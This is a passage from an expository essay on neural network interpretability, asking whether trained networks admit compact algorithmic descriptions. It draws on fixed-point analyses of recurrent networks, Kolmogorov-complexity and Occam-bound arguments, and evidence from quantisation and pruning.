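- new a = 0.75a + 0.25b
- new b = 0.25a + 0.75b

Each step leaves the sum of a and b unchanged and halves the difference between them. If an input moves the state from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the next states are (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.75), and the state approaches (1, 1), so the network has stored the total. An input of (2, −2) has a total of zero, so its effect fades away. This sum-and-difference description is exact. Smolensky notes that purely linear networks always allow such descriptions, because the same form of law governs their patterns and their units. Most useful networks are nonlinear,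 so similar descriptions of them are approximate.

### What the analysis found in recurrent networks

David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a general method for finding these structures in 2013, in *Opening the Black Box*. They defined a quantity that measures how fast the state is moving at each point of the space:

q(h) = ½ |change in h|².

The researchers used gradient descent to reduce q from many starting states, adjusting only the state and keeping the weights fixed. A state where q is zero is a fixed point, and a state where q is very small changes slowly. Near each of these points, they replaced the network's equation with a linear approximation to find which directions are stable.

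"Opening the Black Box" (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) describes a search for fixed points, states at which the dynamics stop changing, in a recurrent network trained to store three bits. The network received brief positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to report the sign of the latest pulse on each. The search found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three bits. Between them were saddle points, which are stable in most directions and unstable in one or a few. A pulse that changes a bit pushes the network's state past a saddle, and it then moves to the neighbouring memory. Nobody had designed this arrangement, and no single unit had to correspond to a bit.

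Also in 2013, Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to compare a network with the brains of monkeys. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to report the direction in which most of the dots moved or the colour of most of them. The researchers found that both kinds of information reached the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, so the brain did not seem to block the irrelevant kind before making the decision.

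Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task and found an approximate line attractor for each cue. The position along the line recorded the evidence so far. Both motion and colour pushed the state off the line. After the cue for motion, the effect of colour died away as the state relaxed back to the line, while the effect of motion remained as a shift along it. After the cue for colour, the reverse happened. The two-unit network similarly keeps the total of (2, 0) and loses (2, −2), but in their network the cue changes which inputs survive.

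The recorded activity of the monkeys' neurons resembled the paths in the network. This makes the mechanism plausible for the brain but doesn't establish it, because the researchers could inspect the forces acting on the state only in the network. In the monkeys, they could see only the paths that the neural activity took.

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network to judge whether reviews, including reviews of films and businesses, were positive or negative. Each network read one word at a time. Although the networks had many units, their states moved mainly in a few dimensions, close to an approximate line attractor. Words such as "good" pushed the state one way along the line, words such as "bad" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little lasting effect. Each network mostly kept a running total of the evidence, and the state's final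 position determined its judgment.

This description can be much shorter than the weights. A hypothetical network with 256 units and a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 5.12 million input weights (256 per word) and about 65,000 recurrent weights. Describing the network as a running total takes about 20,000 numbers, one per word, plus a few hundred to locate the line in the state space. That is roughly one number for every 250 weights. Most of the description is still a list of words and their values, because no rule derives the sentiment of "dull" from its spelling.

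The running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not good". In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a word such as "not" briefly moves the network's state away from the line, into a region where the next few words have a different effect. An account that includes these shifts is more accurate but longer. Reviews are a favourable case for the shorter account, because adding up a score for each word classifies most of them correctly.

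Fixed-point analysis has limits even for recurrent networks. The linear equations are accurate only near the points where researchers derived them, and a network that receives new inputs at every step may spend little time there. The method also describes the fixed points without explaining how the weights produce them. Finally, the tasks were simple. It isn't surprising that researchers found eight distinguishable states in a network that had to store three bits, because storing three bits requires at least eight.

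However, different networks often have the same arrangement of fixed points. In another study from 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks of various designs on a few standard tasks. The detailed geometry of the activity depended on the design, but the number of fixed points and the ways the state moved between them were largely the same. Networks with quite different weights had arrived at a common solution, as one would expect if a description above the matrix operations captures something real.

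### Neurons or populations

Neuroscientists disagree about whether such patterns of movement explain anything by themselves. *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), by David Barack and John Krakauer, describes the two positions. It names one after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and the other after John Hopfield, who modelled memories as stable states of a network.

A Sherringtonian explanation describes what particular neurons do to their inputs and how those neurons are connected. A reflex is the ideal case, since a signal passes from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron along a known route. A Hopfieldian explanation describes the possible states of a whole population of neurons as a space, and the population's movements through that space. Neurons and connections realise the space, but they don't appear in the explanation. Barack and Krakauer favour the Hopfieldian view for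 cognition, because they doubt that anyone will explain thinking by tracing connections between neurons.

Knowing every connection in a nervous system is not enough to explain how it produces behaviour. As an example, He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram did not provide that explanation. They find a similar divide in research on artificial networks. Some researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features connected by particular weights. Others practise representation engineering, which draws on the Hopfieldian view and tries to locate and edit the representation of a whole concept without tracing how the network computes it.

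The Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views compete less in artificial networks than in neuroscience, because researchers have all the weights. They can find a line attractor in the population's activity and then calculate which connections sustain it. The Hopfieldian account, which describes the attractor, is shorter and can apply to networks with different weights. Predicting the effect of deleting a particular unit requires the Sherringtonian account, which describes the connections.

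### Transformers

The transformers behind current language models fit this approach less easily. A recurrent network applies one rule repeatedly, so it makes sense to ask where that rule leads. A transformer's layers usually have different weights, so one layer may change a state that the previous layer left unchanged. A researcher can treat the layers as steps in time, but the rule then changes from step to step.

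One response is to study a simplified transformer whose law stays the same from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, 2023) does this by treating each position in a text as a particle on a sphere and attention as a force between the particles. The paper proves that in simple versions of the model, the particles gather into clusters and eventually into a single one. The result gives some insight into attention in general, but it can't explain what any particular transformer has learned, because the model omits the other main type of layer and its simplest versions have no learned weights.

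Another approach is to study how a transformer's state changes as it reads more text. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from a random generator with a few hidden states. Someone who knew how the generator worked could keep a probability for each hidden state and update the probabilities after every symbol. With three hidden states, the probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. The researchers found a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct points, and it reproduced the fractal pattern that the points form.

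A purely dynamical description could include the moving point, but the rule that moves it is Bayes' theorem, a standard algorithm for updating probabilities. A linear map can show that the information is present without showing that the network uses it, and the generators are far simpler than human language. If the network does use the information, the dynamical and algorithmic descriptions are the same.

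### Whether a dynamical account is an algorithm

The same is true of the running total in the sentiment networks. "Add the value of each word, and answer 'positive' if the total is above zero" is an algorithm by Seiller's definition, which does not require discrete data. The data can be smoothly varying quantities or points in a plane, as well as words.

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, defends a similar position about brains. He argues that neurons compute without manipulating digital symbols. He also adds a level between Marr's algorithm and its physical implementation, called the computational architecture, which is the organised set of components that can carry out the algorithm's operations. This level helps to separate the question of whether a system has digital components from the question of whether it follows an algorithm, which van Gelder treated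 as one. The first question is about the system's architecture, and a system without digital components may still follow an algorithm suited to the components it has.

Trained networks usually run on digital chips, which store every activation to a limited number of digits, so their states are not strictly continuous. Smolensky answered this objection in 1988, when researchers also simulated their networks on digital computers. He argued that discrete and continuous machines can imitate each other, so the important question is which kind of mathematics gives the most powerful analysis. For a line attractor, continuous mathematics is better, since a list of every position along the line would be enormous. For the network that stores three bits, a list of eight states is enough for most purposes.

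How a network learns doesn't settle whether it has an algorithmic explanation. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that gradual error correction drives learning in a wide range of AI systems, from language models to game-playing programs. This supports part of associationism, an old theory that minds learn by slowly strengthening or weakening connections in response to experience. But his conclusion is about learning, and it doesn't imply that a trained network contains only associations, with no procedure to find. He stresses that the results also depend on architectures the associationists never imagined. Sussillo and Barak's network learned by small adjustments and still ended up with eight separate memories.

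However, a dynamical account can fail to be an interesting algorithm. The equation that gives a recurrent network's next state in terms of all its weights is a dynamical description, but it just restates the network's matrix operations. A dynamical account explains more when it shows that the state effectively moves in only a few dimensions and follows a simple law there. In a device like the governor, the law may have no natural steps. A computer could simulate the governor in steps of a thousandth of a second, but those steps would only be a feature of the simulation. Recurrent networks and transformers do run in steps, so they don't have this problem.

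Smolensky's third hypothesis is therefore a weaker objection to algorithmic explanation than it first appears. It rules out a complete, formal and precise description in terms of familiar concepts, but a compact description has to be accurate only to a stated tolerance, and its variables don't have to be familiar concepts. The running total meets this standard to the extent that it predicts a network's verdicts, even though it needs correcting for phrases like "not good". The studies of recurrent networks also give some evidence against a stronger version of the hypothesis, that only the full set of units can yield a good formal description.

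These studies provide much less evidence about a network trained to predict every kind of text. Such a network may have to track thousands of variables, such as the subject of a sentence, the speaker's mood and an unclosed bracket. Each may follow a simple law by itself, but they can also affect one another, as "not" affects "good". The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, so 10,000 variables have about 50 million pairs. If most of these interactions mattered and followed no common pattern, an accurate description of how the network's state changes could be nearly as long as the list of its weights.

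## The argument that learned computations are incompressible

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers understand the code well enough to teach it, but nobody they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suspect this may never change, because a network that copes with a complicated world has to absorb facts that cannot be stated more briefly.

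### Lillicrap and Kording's premises

Their argument has three premises, followed by two conclusions:

1. Understanding a trained network requires a compact description of how it works.
2. A network that performs as well as people in a complicated domain must contain a great deal of information about that domain.
3. Most of that information does not compress.
4. So any description that works, in the sense that it performs the task equally well, must be long.
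5. So nobody can understand such a network in the sense of the first premise.

Lillicrap and Kording qualify these views. They say that compactness has been necessary for understanding "so far", and they allow that someone may one day invent a language that describes trained networks compactly. Such a language would have to let programmers write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training anything.

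They illustrate the second and third premises with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, or perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ counting only plausible ones, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. Knowledge that halves the number of possible Go games is almost useless, because the number left has nearly as many digits.

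The number of possible games is weak evidence, though. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last stone wins. This game can be played in more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways, yet a player who leaves a multiple of four whenever possible plays perfectly. Better evidence is that the long history of books about Go has not reduced strong play to a set of instructions, although the books show only what people have managed to find. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot.

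The third premise is more convincing for everyday knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and Lillicrap and Kording guess that a person may know megabytes about each.

Even if we accept that guess, the conclusion depends on what "compact" means. At one megabyte each, 30,000 kinds of object take up 30 gigabytes. A network with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A description that contained all 30 gigabytes would be far too long for a person to understand, but less than a sixth as long as the weights. (A language model may store more than one person knows, or less about each thing, so the figures are only illustrative.) The argument is therefore much stronger against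 the claim that people can understand the description than against the claim that a description much shorter than the weights exists.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject Marr's comparison with a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Brain cells may each be unique, and their connections can reflect events from years earlier. A network's weights are not interchangeable either, since swapping two of them at random usually changes what the network does. Lillicrap and Kording accept that an approximate description might be useful for something simple, such as eye movements, but they doubt that one could perform a task as complicated as recognising everyday objects.

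This is a good reason not to expect networks to resemble gases. But the bits in a computer's memory aren't interchangeable either, and some have held the same value since the machine started, yet the computer may be running a program that fits on one page. A system can have a short description because its parts are identical and can be averaged over, or because its different parts are organised according to a common procedure.

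### Description length and the counting argument

A string of bits is incompressible if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros have a low Kolmogorov complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Anyone can show that a string is compressible by producing a short program that prints it, but no general method can calculate the length of the shortest one.

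Most strings are incompressible because there aren't enough short programs to produce them all. Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are only 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of at most k bits. Shortening a string of n bits by at least 20 bits requires a program of at most n − 20 bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ of those. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so fewer than one in 2¹⁹, or about 2 in a million, can be shortened that much. This proportion doesn't depend on the length of the string, and 20 bits is a tiny saving for a file the size of a language model.

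Seiller applies the same reasoning to programs. The proportion of programs that have a succinct algorithm, in the sense defined earlier, shrinks towards zero as programs get larger. Seiller concludes that we should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of a large network to have one either.

The counting argument concerns "generic" strings, meaning strings chosen by something like coin tosses. Most possible arrays of pixels look like static and don't compress, but photographs compress well because cameras point at things with edges and surfaces. Similarly, training selects weights for what they do rather than at random. Seiller leaves open whether those weights have succinct algorithms.

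There is some direct evidence that trained weights have structure. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of weights after rounding them. The estimates fall as networks learn and rise when networks overfit, fitting their training examples at the expense of new ones. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) also reports that training creates repeated patterns in the weights. However, weights can have some structure and still need a long description.

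The exact weights can also be less compressible than the function they compute. Training starts from random values, and traces of them may survive in the final digits. If all the weights in Poole and Mackworth's small network had arbitrary final digits, the list of weights would be hard to compress, but "if x, then y; otherwise z" would still describe what the network did. So proving that a particular list of weights is incompressible would not show that the network has no short algorithm.

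### The complexity gap theorem

Rao applies Kolmogorov complexity to functions instead of lists of weights. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the function f for every input. Rao's "complexity gap" theorem states that if an explanation g is significantly simpler than a model f, so that

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f disagree on at least one input.

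If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g). But we assumed that it was, so g and f must disagree on some input.

The theorem is correct, but it does not relate K(f) to the number of weights. Suppose we add a million pairs of hidden units to the small network, and the two units in each pair always cancel each other out. The network has ten million more weights and biases but still computes the same rule, so K(f) does not change. Rao also proves that any function with a short program has an equally short, perfect explanation. To use the theorem against a compact description of a real network, someone would have to show that K(f) is close to the length of the weights, and the theorem provides no way to do that.

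The argument also guarantees only that an explanation and the network disagree on at least one input. The explanation could be right about every input anyone will ever try and wrong about a meaningless string of symbols. We defined a compact description as one that is accurate to a stated tolerance, so a single error need not disqualify it.

Rao has a stronger result for functions that give random yes-or-no answers. A complete table for 20 binary variables has 2²⁰ rows and takes about a million bits. Rao's proof shows that any explanation shorter than about 18 per cent of the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that is too strong. An explanation could list the correct answers for three quarters of the inputs and answer "no" to the rest, which would save a quarter of the bits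 and be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Random functions still have no short and accurate explanations, but a network that had learned one would do no better than chance on new inputs.

Rao also argues that explanations of smooth functions get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows. The calculation divides the input space into small cells and stores one answer for each. With 100 inputs and ten divisions along each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells. But this is only an upper limit on the length, because some smooth functions, such as the sum of the 100 inputs, can be described without 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

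### Terabytes, kilobytes and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a less formal case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the weights to such an explanation. If someone did, it might suggest that a far smaller model would have worked.

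They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

An explanation could be much longer than a kilobyte and still much shorter than a terabyte model. At one gigabyte, it would be a thousandth of the model's length, though no one could keep it in mind. Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, this one is mainly about what people can understand. Hinton's remark is evidence that pedestrian detection has no rules simple enough for people to have found by 2018. It doesn't rule out a longer set of rules, or a short one that nobody had thought of.

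A short description also doesn't guarantee that a small network could do the same job, because the description may take far longer to run. For example, a short program could play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the search. A network that answers in a fraction of a second may need many stored results to replace that search.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about edge cases, the unusual situations that no simple rule covers. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases and that a compressed explanation will leave them out. Since accidents often happen in unusual situations, an explanation could be accurate 99 per cent of the time and miss the cases that matter most. Anyone who proposes a compact description should therefore report its accuracy on rare inputs as well as its average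 accuracy.

However, the same objection applies to representation engineering, the approach they recommend, because a description in terms of a few whole concepts also leaves out edge cases. The objection is to relying on short descriptions of any kind, so it doesn't favour starting from the top over starting from the parts.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove that human-readable rules can't fully describe a language model. Cheng argues that such rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied rules collected from human experts, and that expert systems are much weaker than language models. The proof is flawed because the expert systems of the 1980s contained only the rules that people could put into words and had time to write down. Their failure doesn't show that a much larger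 set of rules, extracted from a trained network, would fail too.

### Bushnaq's argument from generalisation

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued the opposite in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023). Many networks have more weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new data. Bushnaq argues that if such a network still generalises, the mathematics of Bayesian inference implies that it has learned a simple function, and so the algorithm it runs must have a description shorter than its weights.

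As a contrast, Bushnaq imagines fitting internet text with a polynomial, a sum of powers such as 3 + 2x − x², that has 175 billion adjustable coefficients. It could match its training data and would then do terribly on the first new input. Bushnaq compares it to a lookup table with no shorter description. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, does generalise, so he concludes that it is simpler than its size suggests. (GPT-3 is an awkward example, because it trained on more pieces of text than it has weights.)

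Bushnaq agrees with Lillicrap and Kording about what would count as success. He expects that someone who understood the algorithms in a language model could write a decent language model as an ordinary program, without training it. He also expects some of these algorithms to be new to us, as the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to break a signal into frequencies, once was.

### The Occam bound

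The best-known mathematical link between short descriptions and generalisation is the Occam bound, named after the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Karlin (2017) gives a proof in *CSE 522*, a set of lecture notes. First fix a language for describing rules. Suppose that a rule with a description of fewer than L bits is correct on all m training examples, and that new examples come from the same source. Then, except with probability δ, its error rate on new examples is at most

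(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof is another counting argument. If a rule is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it gets m random examples right is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Fewer than 2ᴸ rules have descriptions shorter than L bits, so the chance that any of them with an error rate of at least ε gets all m examples right is below 2ᴸ × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

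The table shows the limits for a million training examples and a 1 per cent chance of failure.

| Length of the description | Highest error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 0.7% |
| 100,000 bits | 6.9% |
| 1 million bits | 69% |
| 160 million bits (10 million weights at 16 bits each) | No limit |

If we describe a network by listing its weights, the bound is usually uninformative, because the formula gives a maximum error rate above 100 per cent. Networks of this size often generalise well, but the bound doesn't imply that they have shorter descriptions. It shows only that short rules which fit the data will probably generalise, and the converse doesn't follow.

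The proof works because there are few short rules. *COS 511* (Sinha, 2019), a set of notes on a course by the computer scientist Rob Schapire, describes a classroom demonstration. Each of 95 students wrote down 20 binary digits, and Schapire compared them with 20 of his own, which came from coin tosses. The best student matched eight of the first ten but only six of the next ten. By luck alone, we would expect about five of 95 students to match at least eight of the first ten. A score that good would have been more impressive if there had been only two students.

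A set of long rules can also be small, as *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) points out. Its example is a small set of programs with gigantic serial numbers. A short formula generates those numbers, so the programs do have short descriptions, but we can fix the example by choosing the programs with coin tosses. Suppose we choose 1,000 enormous programs this way before seeing any data, and one of them gets a million examples right. The same proof limits its error to about 0.001 per cent, again with a 1 per cent chance of failure, even though the program has no short description.

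In practice, none of 1,000 random programs would fit the data. But the example shows that generalisation requires a restricted choice of rules, and shortness is only one possible restriction. A network's design and training method may impose a different one. Sterkenburg (2023) makes the related point in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that the theory's guarantees depend on the set of rules the learner considers, so our prior knowledge limits how far the theory can justify preferring simple rules.

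### Tasks that require long descriptions

Some realistic tasks also require a successful learner to produce a long description. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies a task in which each example is a string of d bits that belongs to one of many groups. Each group has fixed values at certain hidden positions, and the other positions are random. The learner must identify which group a new string belongs to.

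If the learner has seen only one string from a group, it can't tell which bits are fixed and which are noise, so to recognise another member it has to remember much of the string, including the noise. Brown and colleagues prove that when many groups have only one example, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. A dataset of 10,000 examples of 1,000 bits each contains ten million bits. A later paper, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), also concludes that memorisation is necessary in such settings when only one example is relevant.

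Bushnaq said at one point that the description must be shorter than the number of data points. The result contradicts this, since the learner needs many bits for every example, but his main claim could still hold because a network could use even more weights than the task requires. The necessary length can also fall with more data. Once a learner has seen many members of a group, it can work out which positions are fixed and forget the rest. Brown and colleagues show that, for some tasks, a far shorter model would then be almost as accurate.

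### A more careful version of Bushnaq's argument

A later derivation, Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, from a company that studies the internal workings of networks, shows how a network with billions of weights could have a short description. It considers a learner that begins by treating all settings of the weights as equally likely and then updates by Bayes' theorem. The cost of a function, in bits, is

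log₂(volume of all settings / volume of settings that compute nearly the same function).

If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weight settings closely approximates a function, the learner's total error is at most that function's error plus about 1,000 bits, however many weights there are. Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require new inputs to come from the same source as the training data.

The derivation still assumes low cost and concludes that predictions will be good. It also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. A critic responding to Bushnaq's slides on the subject, *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction*, calls the two completely different learning algorithms and doubts that this account explains why real networks generalise.

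Goodfire leaves open how this cost relates to the length of an ordinary program. It guesses that functions with a low cost in a network also have short programs, given a description of the network's design, but expects the reverse to be false for many designs. So the argument from generalisation gives a plausible reason to look for short descriptions, but it does not prove that a particular trained network has one.

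### Stored facts and the procedure that uses them

In the debate, Segerie objected that a chess program may have memorised how to play many endgames, with no short description of how it plays them. Bushnaq replied that some parts of a network probably do just store data, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother. He thinks these parts are easy to understand because they work like a database, and that the hard part is the procedure for choosing which facts to look up and what to do with them.

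A description of a network therefore has two parts:

total length = length of the stored facts + length of the procedure.

In the networks that classified reviews, the stored facts are the values of the words, and the procedure is adding them up. A person can understand this procedure without memorising the values. Similarly, facts about balloons could make a full description of a network long without making the procedure that uses them hard to explain.

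Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division, into compact principles and incompressible data. But their principles are the network's design and learning rule, which explain how the network came to contain the information. Bushnaq hopes to find principles in the trained network that explain how it uses the information. Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't rule out such principles, because it is about the amount of information, not how the network organises it.

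Stored facts and procedures may not always be easy to separate. A rule of thumb in Go that applies only to one pattern of stones in one corner resembles a stored fact because no general principle implies it, but it also resembles a procedure because it specifies a move. If a network's skill consisted of millions of such rules, each with its own exceptions, setting them aside as facts would leave almost nothing to explain. Whether the network had a compact algorithm would then depend on how much the rules had in common.

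### A recipe for the weights

In the Go example, the trained weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go and other games by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short. Anyone with the code, the network design and the starting number for the random number generator could, in principle, repeat the training and get the same weights. The weights are therefore not generic in the sense of the counting argument.

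*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that by this measure, AlphaZero learned almost no information, which is clearly the wrong conclusion. The measure ignores how much computing a description requires. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, which counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

The training code specifies how to produce the weights. It is not a faithful explanation of the finished network, because its steps are games of self-play and small changes to the weights, whereas the steps in a forward pass turn a board position into a move. Someone who repeated the training would get the weights again without learning why the network ranks one move above another. For language models, the full training procedure is also long, because it includes the training text, which is often larger than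 the weights.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the length of a similar recipe in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of pictures, and both have the pictures and the same training code. Bob trains a network on the labels received so far and uses it to predict the next batch, so Alice sends only enough bits to correct his predictions. By the end, Bob can train the same network as Alice without receiving any weights. The researchers subtract the bits that the finished network would have needed to encode the same labels from the total Alice sent. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average difference is an upper limit on the description length of the weights, given the pictures and the training procedure.

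Across 540 networks trained on one collection of small pictures, the difference correlated at about 0.92 with the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones. Results were similar for 99 networks trained on a harder collection. This fits the idea that networks with shorter descriptions generalise better. But the measure is built from errors on pictures that each intermediate network had not yet seen, so we would expect it to track performance on new pictures anyway. Yang and colleagues say it is debated whether reasoning from simplicity still works for such large networks.

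Even a short description that doesn't mention training can fail to explain anything. Suppose a short program generates a fixed list of random weight settings, and one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computes nearly the same function as a given network. The position of the first match takes about 1,000 bits to write down. The program and that position would together be a compact description of the network's behaviour, but they would only produce another set of matrices. To explain the network as an algorithm, a description has to be short because it captures the steps of the computation.

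## How far trained networks have been compressed

Engineers routinely shrink trained networks, because a smaller file costs less to store and run. Reports of how far they have got often mix up three quantities:

- the bits needed to store the weights, or weights close to them
- the bits needed to reproduce the network's behaviour to a stated accuracy, by any means
- the length of an account that a person could read

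Poole and Mackworth's small network has eleven weights and biases, which take 176 bits at 16 bits each. Listing the network's output for every possible input takes 8 bits, one per input. The rule "if x, then y; otherwise z" takes 200 bits at 8 bits per character, so for a network this small the readable description is the longest of the three.

An algorithmic explanation has to set out steps and match them to the network's activations, so the most directly relevant measure is the length of a readable account. The amount of information needed to reproduce the network's behaviour still matters because it sets a minimum for that length. If reproducing the behaviour takes a gigabyte, no complete account can be shorter.

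### Rounding and removing weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version that moves any weight outside a chosen range to the nearest end and rounds the rest to evenly spaced points. With a range from −1 to 1 and points 0.25 apart, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.5 and a weight of 1.3 becomes 1. There are nine points, so each weight takes about 3.2 bits instead of the usual 16. More advanced methods give each small group of weights its own scale and choose the rounding that minimises the change in a layer's output on sample inputs, rather than the change in the weights themselves.

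Language models tolerate this surprisingly well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that models rounded to fewer than 2 bits per weight can keep much of their usefulness. Engineers can go lower by rounding during training as well, so that the network adapts to coarse weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats low precision as a loss of effective size, following Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, who fitted the formula

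effective weights = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where N is the number of weights, P the bits per weight and γ a fitted constant. If γ were 2, a network with 2-bit weights would perform like one with 63 per cent as many precise weights, and 4 bits would raise this to 86 per cent. Coarser weights may therefore have to be more numerous, so total bits are a fairer measure than bits per weight.

Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. A network that keeps one weight in ten shrinks to about 13% of its original size rather than 10%, because the file must also record which weights remain. The remaining weights take 1.6 bits per original weight and the record takes about 0.47, so the total falls from 16 bits per original weight to about 2.1.

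Rounding or pruning a network makes the numbers in its matrices less precise or fewer, but the network still multiplies those matrices in the same order, so neither method describes it at a level above matrix operations.

### Structure in the leading digits

Rounding works partly because the final digits of a weight matter little. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, the 2026 study whose estimates fell as networks learned, supports this with a measurement in four steps:

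1. Round every weight to a fixed number of bits, typically eight.
2. Put the first bits of all the weights in one grid, the second bits in another, and so on.
3. Cut each grid into blocks of four by four.
4. Look up each block in a table that records how often very small programs print it. Blocks that many programs print count as simple, and repeated blocks add little.

The researchers then compared this total with the total for random weights. In 100 image models with up to 100 million weights, the leading bits were simpler than random ones, while the lowest bits looked random. In five image classifiers, the structure lay mainly in the five leading bits, and rounding the weights to between 4 and 6 bits did not greatly reduce accuracy. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend during training in networks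 whose weights take only two values.

The method can miss a great deal of structure. For example, it would treat a grid of the binary digits of π as random. The researchers also acknowledge that adding up the grids ignores anything they share, so the estimate may be too high. The estimate is better evidence that training creates some regularity than it is of the length of the weights' shortest description.

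### Whether longer training leaves less to compress

If training packs information into the weights, networks that have read more text should be harder to round. Kumar and colleagues found this in 2024, after training 465 language models. Their formula for the loss that rounding adds is

added loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c),

where D is the amount of training text, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. They concluded that beyond some point, extra training text makes the rounded model worse.

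Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute this explanation. They followed six families of public models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. In one family, SmolLM3, the error from rounding rose early, then stayed fairly steady for about ten trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

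The researchers then trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error was about the same each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, the error grew more slowly as the amount of text increased in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in a 160-million-weight one. Averaging weights from several points in training also reduced the error. So two networks may differ in how much error rounding causes because of how their training ended, not because one has learned more.

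Urdshals and colleagues connect rounding to description length through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the set of good weight settings shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε shrinks. If a network has two weights, u and v, and its excess loss is u² + v², the settings with an excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying a good setting takes one more bit, and λ is 1. If the excess loss is just u², the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so halving ε adds only half a bit, and λ is ½.

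λ is d/2 for a model with d weights and no redundancy, and it is smaller for neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a code can describe a good enough model of n examples in about λ log n bits, however many weights the model has.

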